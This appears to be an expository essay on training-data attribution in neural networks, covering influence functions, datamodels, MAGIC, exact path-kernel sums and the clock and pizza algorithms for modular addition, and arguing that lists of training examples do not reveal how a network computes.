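Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not fragile. They point out that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on the exact result of retraining. That is a fair defence of using the formula to clean data, but a much weaker defence of using it to explain predictions by example. A user who reads "it's a cat because these were cats" will take it as a claim about how the network learned, and the estimates had almost no correlation with what happened when Bae and colleagues retrained the network with an example removed.

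In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) make a similar change to the question when only the finished model is available. They describe the task as measuring how sensitive the model is to each training example, and they propose further training of the finished model as the standard for judging estimates.

### The same examples for every cat

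Some methods give nearly the same list of training examples for every input with the same predicted label. One is representer points, a method that writes the output of a network's last layer as a sum with one term per training example. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner found that it returned the same three training pictures, in the same order, for four different test pictures of one class.

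The term for training example $i$ and test input $x$ is $\alpha_i\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is the representation that enters the last layer and $\alpha_i$ depends on how badly the network fits example $i$. Only $\phi(x)$ depends on the test input, and it is almost the same for two test pictures of cats, so the training examples with the largest errors top the lists for both. When Sui and colleagues added a correction for curvature, the four pictures got different lists.

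Influence functions can also return the same examples for quite different inputs because they rank outliers highly, as the dot products did in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. *RelatIF* (2020) proposes measuring each example's influence relative to its overall effect on the weights, which amounts to replacing a dot product with a cosine.

Amin and Khanna, in *On the Support Vector Effect in DNNs*, trace the problem to the practice of using only the last layer to save computation. If a network makes no errors on its training data, its last layer behaves like a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a few training examples close to it. Only those examples get large scores, and the same ones may get them for every prediction. In the extreme case, a method could attribute all the correct predictions for a class to one mislabelled picture. When they used all the layers, they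 found that influence was spread over more examples.

A list like this can still be accurate, since a few borderline pictures may determine the boundary between cats and dogs for every photograph of a cat. But the list then explains only the boundary and gives no information specific to the photograph someone asked about.

### Effects of groups

Scores for single examples can also mislead about the combined effect of several examples. In the worked example, removing 1, 2 and 3 together leaves only 10, so the mean rises by 6. But the three true leave-one-out effects add up to only 2, and the influence estimates add up to only 1.5.

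Duplicates are the biggest problem with using leave-one-out effects. Suppose the training data contains two copies of an unusual cat photograph. Removing either copy barely changes the prediction because the other remains, so each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, even though removing both might change the prediction. Estimating these effects more accurately would not help, since the correct values are near zero.

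Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as all the patients from one hospital, because their formula depends on the model not changing much. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the straight-line approximation grew sharply as they removed more of the training data. Many methods still predict a group's effect by adding up the scores of its individual examples. *STRIDE* (2026) defines attribution for sets of examples and explicitly assumes this additivity. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores a set as a unit, by how much more uncertain the model's prediction would be if the model had been trained without that set.

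### Better estimators

One reply to all these failures is to learn the effects from experiments. The method in *Datamodels* (2022) trains many networks on random subsets of the data, records their outputs for a test picture, and fits a formula with one coefficient for each training example:

$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

To test the formula, the experimenters took new subsets of small photographs, trained 100 networks on each subset, and averaged those networks' outputs. The formula's predictions matched the averages almost perfectly.

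Simple addition works so well, even though groups can behave as they do in the worked example, partly because the coefficients describe average effects over many random subsets. If each subset holds half of the data, one copy of the unusual cat photograph is often present without the other, so both copies get some of the credit that leave-one-out misses. The main drawback is the computation needed to train so many networks.

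Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, takes another route. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the same training data always produces the same network. The output then depends only on a list $w$ with one weight per training example, and they write it as

$$f(w) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(w))$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the whole of training and $\phi$ measures the finished network's output for one input. An algorithm works backwards through every training step and computes the exact derivative of $f$ with respect to each entry of $w$. This needs no Hessian inverse and no assumption that training reached a minimum.

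They tested it by removing random sets containing 1% of the training data. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between the predicted and true losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. So deep networks do not inevitably produce the low correlations that Basu and colleagues reported.

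The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so the developer has to adjust them first. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such derivative predicts the effect of removing any subset of the training data, but computing it takes about as much computation as training the model. Explaining a single answer from a large language model would therefore require something like a second training run.

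Removing a random 1% of the training examples is also a fairly weak test of group effects. A random 1% would include both copies of a duplicated photograph only about once in 10,000 draws. A method that accurately predicts the effect of removing random sets may still be wrong about the effect of removing every photograph of a cat on a sofa.

### Which counterfactual?

Even exact methods can disagree. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that a claim about influence is incomplete until it specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the training example, and the process that turns this change into a new model. Common methods make different choices:

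| Method | Behaviour | Change to the example | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output score | Add an artificial loss | One update |
| Gradient similarity | Loss | Give it more weight | One update |
| Trajectory methods | Loss | Give it more weight | Add up effects along the training path |
| Influence functions | Loss | Give it very slightly more weight | Find the new minimum nearby |
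| Leave-one-out | Any | Remove it | Retrain |

Li and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing. This model has a single minimum, so they could compute each version of influence accurately and rule out approximation error. Explaining the raw score for a label still gave a significantly different ranking from explaining the loss, and the ranking after one training step was almost uncorrelated with the one based on $H^{-1}$.

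The table's first row connects influence to the nearest neighbours of the previous section. Li and colleagues show that the dot product of two representations exactly measures the effect of an unusual intervention, one training step that pushes up the last layer's output for the training example, whatever its label. The dot product gives the resulting change in that layer's output for the new input. Similarity and influence are therefore more closely related than they first appear, but people who ask which pictures led the network to predict "cat" are not asking about this intervention.

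Some of the disagreement that Schoenegger and Roth found between families of methods may also arise because the methods consider different changes to training. Two lists of examples can differ without either being wrong, so a user needs to know which change a list describes.

### Following the training path

Trajectory methods estimate what would have happened if one training step had left out an example. The omission shifts the weights slightly, and every later step passes the shift on in altered form. For plain gradient descent, the estimated effect on the loss for a test example is

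$$\eta_{s}\,\nabla l(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla l(z,\theta_{s})$$

where $s$ is the step that left out $z$, $T$ is the number of steps, $\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the curvature at that point. Like MAGIC, this works for networks that never reach a minimum.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between such formulas and AdamW, the training procedure most developers now use. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight according to its past gradients, so leaving out an example also changes the size of later steps, which the formula above ignores. The paper derives a version for AdamW and compares both formulas with the true effect of omitting an example from one step. With the AdamW version, the rank correlation with the true effect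 rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, a small language model, at the lowest learning rate tested.

The estimates were much worse at higher learning rates. For a small image classifier, the corrected correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.09 as the learning rate rose a hundredfold. The straight-line approximation adds a small error at each step, and larger steps add larger errors. These errors accumulate, so the estimates are least reliable for examples the network saw early in training. The correlations here aren't directly comparable with those for MAGIC, which concern removing many examples from the whole of training.

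### Deleting and rewriting

If a high score identifies an example that shaped a behaviour, deleting enough such examples should change that behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to rank the question-and-answer pairs in the models' final training data. In one pair with a high helpful score, the question asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer was a refusal. In one of the harmful pairs, the answer was a confident comparison of two obscure pieces of music.

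They then retrained each model after either deleting the 2.5% of the data at one end of the ranking or doubling its weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what was predicted. But when they kept the same questions and rewrote the answers, the models' behaviour shifted strongly in the intended direction, more than when they rewrote random examples.

The ranking therefore identified examples that can change the model when their answers are rewritten, though it failed to predict the effect of deleting them. One possible reason is that other examples contain the same information as the deleted ones, so deleting them has little effect, while a rewritten answer adds new information. The result suggests that the ranking could help developers who want to change a model, but it weakens the claim that the top-ranked examples cause the model's present behaviour.

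In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) established which data was responsible before testing influence methods. They chose several grammatical patterns, such as the one in "the boy hurt himself", and a set of facts, such as the capital of Poland. For each one, they trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences that contained it. They looked for test cases that only the first model got right, which showed that the removed sentences had made the difference as a group. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

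### A perfect score

These errors vary widely between methods, and MAGIC shows that some of them can become very small. If there were no errors at all, and a developer could look up the network's output for a photograph under every possible training set, the developer would know which training pictures changed the prediction, individually and in groups.

It would not show how the network computes the prediction. In the expression $f(w) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(w))$, the scores describe how the output changes with the data weights $w$. The steps from pixels to label all lie inside $\phi$, and the scores do not separate them. If two networks would give the same output for this photograph whatever dataset both were trained on, their scores for it are identical, however differently they compute that output. When Koh and Liang introduced their method, they made a similar distinction between earlier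 work, which explained predictions in terms of the model, and their own aim of explaining where the model came from.

Suppose every cat in the training data has pointed ears and is sitting on a sofa. Deleting some of those pictures could weaken a network that detects ears and a network that detects sofas by the same amount. A developer could tell the two networks apart without changing the training data, by editing the sofa out of a new photograph and running each network on the edited version.

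## Writing a prediction as an exact sum over training examples

A developer can trace how a training run built up a network's output, whereas a leave-one-out effect compares the network with another one trained on different data. Each training step changes the weights, and therefore the output, by a sum with one term per example. The final output equals the output before training plus these terms added over all the steps. This is the strongest case for explaining predictions by examples, because the sum exists for any input, needs neither retraining nor a Hessian, and is exact in recent versions.

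### How a training step divides among the examples

Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on the summed loss. (With the average loss, every term below is divided by $n$.) Step $s$ changes the weights by

$$\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla l(z_i, \theta_s)$$

The loss on example $i$ depends on the weights only through the network's output $f(x_i, \theta)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $l'_{i,s}\,\nabla f(x_i,\theta_s)$, where $l'_{i,s}$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. For squared loss, this rate is the error, which is the output minus the right answer.

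If the step is very small, the output for a new input $x$ changes by about the gradient of that output times the change in the weights:

$$f(x,\theta_{s+1}) - f(x,\theta_s) \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} l'_{i,s}\, K_s(x, x_i), \qquad K_s(x,x_i) = \langle \nabla f(x,\theta_s), \nabla f(x_i,\theta_s)\rangle$$

$K_s$ is large if the same changes to the weights would raise the output for both inputs. An example therefore has a large effect on the output for $x$ if the network gets the example badly wrong and the two gradients point in similar directions. Over all $T$ steps,

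$$f(x,\theta_T) \approx f(x,\theta_0) - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{s=0}^{T-1} l'_{i,s}\, K_s(x,x_i)$$

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) derives this result for infinitely small steps, where the approximation becomes exact. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and a kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples. The sum of $K_s$ over all of training is called the path kernel.

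For example, suppose a model with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, starts at $w = 0$ and learns from the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) with the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. The gradient of the output with respect to $w$ is $x$, so $K(x,x') = xx'$. One gradient step of size 0.1 raises $w$ to 0.5, and the output at $x = 0.9$ becomes 0.45.

| Training point | Distance from 0.9 | Error before the step | Kernel value | Contribution |
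|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| (2, 2) | 1.1 | −2 | 1.8 | 0.36 |

The farther point contributes four times as much as the nearer one, because its error and its kernel value are both twice as large. A user who saw only the nearest neighbour would see the source of only a fifth of the answer.

The sum is exact here even though the step isn't tiny, because the gradient of $wx$ doesn't depend on $w$. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the sum is exact for linear models in general. For other models, they show that the error is of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes.

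### From approximate to exact

The error arises because the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the output is $w^2$ and a step takes $w$ from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying the gradient at the start, 2, by the step size, 0.5, gives a rise of 1, but the true rise is 1.25. The average gradient over the step is 2.5, which gives exactly 1.25.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, use this average for the new input. They replace its gradient with

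$$\phi_s(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x,\; \theta_s + u(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)\big)\, du$$

The sum is then exact for steps of any size, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The gradients of the training examples don't have to be averaged, because training computed them only once per step, at the weights at the start of that step.

In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at several points along each step. Bell and colleagues trained a small network to separate three clusters of points in 100 dimensions. With 100 integration points per step, the sum matched the network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the match depended heavily on the number of integration points. A single point, as used in earlier work, was not accurate enough, so the researchers used up to 200.

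These results covered simple gradient descent. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, extended them to AdamW, which mixes each batch's gradient with those of earlier batches and applies weight decay by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. Their formula is

$$f(x,\theta_T) = f(x,\theta_0) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{s=0}^{T-1} \phi_s(x)\, g_s(z_i) - \sum_{s=0}^{T-1} \phi_s(x)\, \eta_s\lambda\theta_s$$

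where $g_s(z_i)$ is the part of step $s$ that comes from example $i$, $\eta_s$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. The last sum belongs to no example. It can be large: in one of Eichin and colleagues' case studies, weight decay had more influence than the examples late in training. Even the terms for single examples are not fully separate, because AdamW rescales each of them using the recent gradients of all the examples.

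Eichin and colleagues checked how often the sum gave the same decision as the network. One of their networks, a transformer (the type behind most language models), learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113.

| Network | Task | Agreement, 10 integration points | Agreement, 100 integration points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Photographs of cats and dogs | 99.7% | 100% |
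| Transformer | Addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 100% |

The transformer's training run was by far the longest of the three, at 1,939 steps, which may be why a coarse integral was so inaccurate for it. An explanation based on 10 points would have summed to the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) gives formulas for several common training procedures, including Adam. They describe the network's expected output over all the batches that training might have drawn, with an error proportional to the step size. ExPLAIND's formula instead describes one particular run, which is what a user asking about one network's answer needs.

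The exact sum takes a lot of computation. Storing every term requires a number for each combination of training step, weight, example and output. A model with a million weights and ten outputs, trained for 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples, would require 100 trillion numbers. Programs can add up many of these as they go instead of storing each one, but they still need the weights from every step. Eichin and colleagues had only 37 saved checkpoints for a language model with 1.7 billion weights, so they simulated one update at each checkpoint with a freshly sampled batch. The sum accurately reproduced the effects of the simulated updates, but it did not trace the model's output back to the text the model had learned from.

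### What a contribution means

If training in the one-weight example continues, $w$ approaches 1, the output at 0.9 approaches 0.9, and the contributions approach 0.18 and 0.72. But if a developer removes either point and retrains, $w$ still approaches 1, because one point is enough to determine it, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. The larger contribution accurately measures how much training on (2, 2) changed the output in this run, but it doesn't show that the output depended on having that point.

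To look for this gap in practice, Eichin and colleagues retrained the cat and dog network on random halves of its data and used the contributions to predict the new outputs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the actual outputs, about the same as the 0.05 for two established attribution methods. They warn against reading the contributions as causal claims. The contributions describe only one training run, so a low correlation with retraining doesn't make them wrong.

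The exact sum is also not unique. Bell and colleagues average the gradient along a straight line between the old and new weights, but they note that other paths are equally valid, such as changing one weight at a time. The choice of path can change how the credit is divided. Suppose an output is the product of two weights, and one step raises both from 1 to 2, the first because of example A and the second because of example B. The output rises by 3. Along the straight line, each example gets 1.5. If the first weight moves before the second, A gets 1 and B gets 2. Both divisions add up to exactly 3. The difference shrinks as training steps get smaller, but for steps of ordinary size, an exact sum isn't enough to determine how much credit an example deserves.

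### How many examples share the credit

An exact sum has a term for every training example, but a short list would still be a fair summary if a handful of terms made up most of the total. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how credit for a prediction is spread across training examples. They approximated trained networks with kernel machines that compared inputs by the gradients of the finished network. The kernel machines ranked test inputs by confidence in much the same order as the networks did, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.88.

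Engel and colleagues never found a prediction dominated by a few training examples. The top examples contributed little compared with the many ordinary ones, so the researchers concluded that showing only the top images is "potentially misleading". They suspect that their use of cosine similarity partly explains the spread. With dot products, the bulk of the contributions was less spread out, but the stand-in followed the network less closely. For one image classifier, the rank correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.66. The exact path kernel also uses dot products, so its credit may be more concentrated.

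Terms can also cancel. If the one-weight model had a third training point, (1, −1), its contribution of −0.09 would cancel that of (1, 1). In a network with many thousands of examples, very large positive and negative totals could sum to a modest output, and a list of the top five contributors would show neither total.

### A kernel machine in name

The path kernel makes a network's output equal to a weighted sum of comparisons with every training example. But the network doesn't compute this sum when it labels a photograph, because the sum requires the network's weights from every step of training, and the network has only the final ones. The path kernel therefore doesn't seem to answer Dodge's objection.

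There is also a dispute over whether the result is a kernel machine at all. By the usual definition, a kernel machine's output is

$$b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

where $b$ is a constant, the coefficients $a_i$ don't depend on the new input, and $k$ is symmetric, along with a further technical condition. In Domingos's version, $b$ is the untrained network's output for $x$, and each $a_i$ is an average of $l'_{i,s}$ weighted by $K_s(x,x_i)$. Both change with $x$. Courtois and colleagues call the dependence of the coefficients on $x$ "difficult to interpret".

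Bell and colleagues argue that a trained network is, in general, an ensemble of kernel machines, one for each training step. It reduces to a single kernel machine if the derivative of the loss stays constant throughout training and the untrained network gives the same output for every input. They meet the second condition by setting the last layer's weights to zero. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) states that the sum cannot reduce to a kernel machine without the second condition.

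Bell and colleagues meet the second condition by treating log-probabilities as the network's outputs, even though errors shrink as a network learns. The loss on a picture of a cat is then minus the log-probability of "cat", and its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. The error still affects training, but it is now part of the gradient and therefore of the kernel. The coefficients contain only the labels and the step size, so nearly all the information the network uses is in the kernel, as Bell and colleagues observe.

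Ordinary kernel machines are easy to explain because a person chooses the kernel before training. The kernel is often a simple function of distance, so anyone can check why two inputs count as similar. A path kernel gives its user no such simple rule. Bell and colleagues found that the values of their exact kernel were not proportional to the distance between inputs, and that some training points near the boundary between classes carried extra weight.

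### Why does the network treat these inputs as alike?

The path kernel measures how similar two photographs are by comparing the network's gradients for both of them throughout training. The similarity therefore depends on the network it was supposed to explain, and a list of training examples' contributions to an answer leaves unexplained why the network treats two inputs as alike. Each kernel value adds up one product for every weight, and the total doesn't show which weights mattered. Eichin and colleagues keep these products separate, which lets them connect examples to parts of the network.

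Even a complete and exact list of the training examples' contributions can fail to show which feature a model uses. Suppose every cat in the training data has pointed ears and sits on a sofa, and no other photograph contains either. Two models each have one weight, $w$, which starts at zero. The first outputs $w$ if a photograph contains pointed ears and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for sofas. The two models have the same gradients on every training example, so they take the same steps and finish with the same weight. For a new photograph of a cat with pointed ears on a sofa, each training example makes the same contribution in both models. Editing the sofa out of the photograph would change only the second model's output.

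Recomputing the path kernel sum for the edited photograph would give a different list of contributions from the training examples. But this is an experiment on the network, and comparing the network's outputs for the two photographs would show the effect of the edit without either list.

Courtois and colleagues ran into the problem with a real network. Its input was a row of 64 positions with marks at two of them, and it had to decide whether the middle position lay between the marks. It learned to answer correctly for all 2,016 possible inputs. When they compared inputs by the cosine similarity between their gradients at the end of training, the inputs most similar to a given one were those that shared exactly one mark with it. Beyond that, they found it very hard to tell from the kernel alone what the network was doing.

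Courtois and colleagues learned more by plotting the gradients themselves, which are the features behind the similarity scores. The inputs fell into three groups: both marks on the left, both on the right, or one on each side of the middle. This grouping is close to an explanation of the task, and they could recognise it because the task was so simple. They doubt that the approach would work as well for images.

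### Do networks store their data?

Domingos concluded from the theorem that deep networks in effect memorise their training data and use it directly for prediction, and that their weights are a superposition of the training examples. The University of Washington's *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"* (2020) contrasts this with the prevailing view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data.

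The idea that a network stores its training examples and combines them to make predictions is partly true. Under plain gradient descent, the final weights equal the starting weights plus a sum of terms from the examples. But these terms are computed from gradients rather than being the examples themselves, and each gradient depends on what the network has already learned from all the other examples. Guo and colleagues defend a version of the idea that allows for this, in which training stores information about the data in gradient features that change over time, and a prediction retrieves and combines that information.

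Some objections to kernel theories of learning are about a different result, that the kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide networks. A forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, argues that theories based on this limit leave out the feature learning that happens in real networks. Guo and colleagues agree that the fixed-kernel theory fails for networks of finite width, whose kernels change with the data. The path kernel includes these changes, so the objection doesn't refute Domingos's theorem. But the objection does count against the conclusion that networks find no new representations, because a similarity measure that changes during training is something the network has learned.

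In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of learning by training two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces. They kept the first layer of one network fixed. Both networks fitted the training data equally well, but the one that could change its first layer made far fewer errors on new faces. Its first layer had learned to pick out the pixels where glasses appear.

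They then examined a network that detected lipstick with 91% accuracy. Its first layer gave most weight to the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered the accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. The training examples that contributed most to one of this network's predictions would probably have been faces wearing lipstick, and a user who saw them would have had no reason to look at the eyes.

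The clearest evidence comes from a model that really is a kernel machine. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained one on arithmetic modulo 61, using the kernel

$$k(x,x') = (x^{\top} M x')^2$$

where the matrix $M$ determines which combinations of input features count towards similarity. They repeated two steps. First, they solved for the coefficients that fit the training examples perfectly. Then they measured which directions in the input most affected the model's output, and used the result as the new $M$.

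In every round, the output was exactly a weighted sum over the same training examples, and the training loss was zero. The model got almost every new problem wrong for the first eight rounds, then its accuracy on them rose sharply to 100%. The coefficients also changed, but they follow from $M$ and the labels, so the improvement came from changes in $M$, which determines what the model treats as similar. $M$ had gradually developed a striped pattern throughout the early rounds. Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that kernel machines with such a pattern do modular arithmetic using a method based on Fourier transforms, which earlier researchers had also found in neural networks.

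So a model can predict by comparing inputs with stored examples and still have learned an algorithm. This is consistent with Domingos's theorem, but we can't see the algorithm from the list of contributions. Mallinar and colleagues found it by studying the matrix inside the kernel.

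## Why the training examples do not reveal the computation

Modular addition is a good test of whether training examples can reveal a mechanism, because researchers know in detail how small networks do it. It works like arithmetic on a clock face. Eight hours after 6 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 6 + 8 = 2 modulo 12. Each training example is a solved sum that anyone can read and check, so if a reader could work out a network's steps from its training examples for any task, it should be this one.

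### The clock algorithm

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The finished network answered nearly all the other sums correctly. From its weights and internal values, they worked out that it places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles.

Write $w = 2\pi k/n$, where $n$ is the modulus and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. To add $a$ and $b$, the network takes three steps:

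1. It turns $a$ into the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $b$ into the point $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. It multiplies the coordinates of these points to find the point at the combined angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score, which is highest for the right answer:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc$$

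On an ordinary clock face, $n = 12$ and $k = 1$, so each hour takes up 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 2 is at 60 degrees.

With 113 possible answers, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the best wrong answer, which would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network adds up the scores from five frequencies. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around a circle, so a wrong answer next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

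### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and described a different one. They trained two kinds of transformer on sums modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which mixes information from different positions in the input in proportions that depend on the input. The other used fixed, equal proportions, so its attention could average the two numbers' points but not multiply their coordinates. This transformer still learned to answer every sum correctly.

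This network starts with the same points on a circle and takes their midpoint:

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

On a clock face, 8 + 6 makes 2, and the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. 1 + 1 also makes 2, but its midpoint is at 1, on the opposite side of the face. The midpoints of all the pairs that make 2 lie on the line through 1 and 7, so each answer has two opposite slices of the circle, like those of a pizza.

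To give both slices the same answer, the network doubles the midpoint's angle. The direction of 7 is 210 degrees, which doubles to 420, and the direction of 1 is 30 degrees, which doubles to 60. Both results are the position of 2. The network can do this without multiplying its inputs together, because

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

and ordinary network units can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score for an answer $c$ is approximately

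$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap between the two numbers. For arithmetic modulo 12 with one frequency, the factor is $|\cos(\pi(a-b)/12)|$.

| Sum | Right answer | Pizza factor | Clock score, right answer | Clock score, best wrong answer | Pizza score, right answer | Pizza score, best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
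| 7 + 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 8 + 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the face and every answer scores zero. The same happens for 7 + 1 and 9 + 3, although their answers are 8 and 12. A pizza network with only this circle could not tell these sums apart, but a clock network could.

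Real networks reduce the problem by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network answered 32.8% of sums correctly when they restricted it to one circle, and 91.4% with three circles.

It took longer to find out how trained networks double the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the work is spread over hundreds of units. Each unit responds to midpoints in one direction, at some angle $\phi$, and its connections to the output are set to almost exactly twice that angle. Adding up the units approximates an integral, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle under a curve:

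$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Here ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The right-hand side is the clock score again, apart from the constant. Yip and colleagues also found that the networks use extra frequencies, each twice a main one, to compensate for sums where the pizza factor is close to zero.

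### What a list of solved sums would show

Suppose a user asks why a network answered 2 to 8 + 6, and a program responds with similar sums from the training data. If the program compares raw inputs, it might show 8 + 5 = 1 and 8 + 7 = 3 because they also contain an 8. It would show the same sums for any network trained on the same data.

A better program would compare the network's representations just before the output. At a single frequency, the clock network represents a sum by the point $(\cos w(a+b), \sin w(a+b))$, and the pizza network uses the same point multiplied by the pizza factor. The factor changes the point's distance from the centre but not its direction. If the program measures similarity by cosine, which ignores length, it gives both networks the same ranking, except for sums such as 10 + 4, whose pizza factor is zero. The nearest neighbours of 8 + 6 would be other sums that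 make 2, such as 7 + 7, 1 + 1 and 9 + 5.

If the program measures distance instead, the two networks can get different lists, but they can also get the same one. In the pizza network, three sums have exactly the same representation as 8 + 6, because they also make 2 and have the same pizza factor: 6 + 8, 12 + 2 and 2 + 12. In the clock network, all the sums that make 2 have the same representation, so these three are a correct list of nearest neighbours there too. A user who saw them couldn't tell which network had produced the answer.

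The list does show that the network groups sums by their answer, even when they have no number in common, which suggests that it has learned more than a table of separate facts. But neither network adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if the total is too big, as a person would, and a user who saw 7 + 7 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 2 might well conclude that it does.

Attribution scores contain more information about the network than a bare list of training examples. Many attribution methods multiply gradients together, so they may well score the same training sum differently in the clock and pizza networks, whose gradients differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how the network's score for an answer responds to small changes in the representation of each input number. In the pizza network, the gradients for the two numbers were almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.99, because averaging treats both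 numbers alike. The cosine was 0.33 in the clock network.

The user would still receive only a number beside each solved sum. The score for 7 + 7 or 1 + 1 does not describe the network multiplying coordinates or taking a midpoint, and neither does an exact sum based on a path kernel. Someone who already had formulas for both algorithms could calculate the scores expected under each and compare them with the real scores. This would help them choose between the two explanations, but someone would first have to find those explanations by other means.

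### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10.

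A network can narrow down an answer in a similar way. Each first-layer unit has one frequency and becomes active only if the answer belongs to a certain set of numbers that are neighbours on that frequency's circle. A single set leaves many possible answers, but sets from several frequencies overlap at the right one. McCracken and colleagues call this an approximate version of the theorem because the sets have blurred edges and the frequencies don't have to divide the modulus. They prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies they counted in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks grew at about that rate.

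They also accept that very different clock or pizza circuits could carry out this algorithm, where a circuit is the set of internal components that performs a particular computation. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can write with different data structures. So whether there is one algorithm or two depends partly on how detailed the description is. The abstract description explains why both kinds of network use several frequencies, but a reader needs the more detailed description to predict that a one-circle pizza network fails on 8 + 2.

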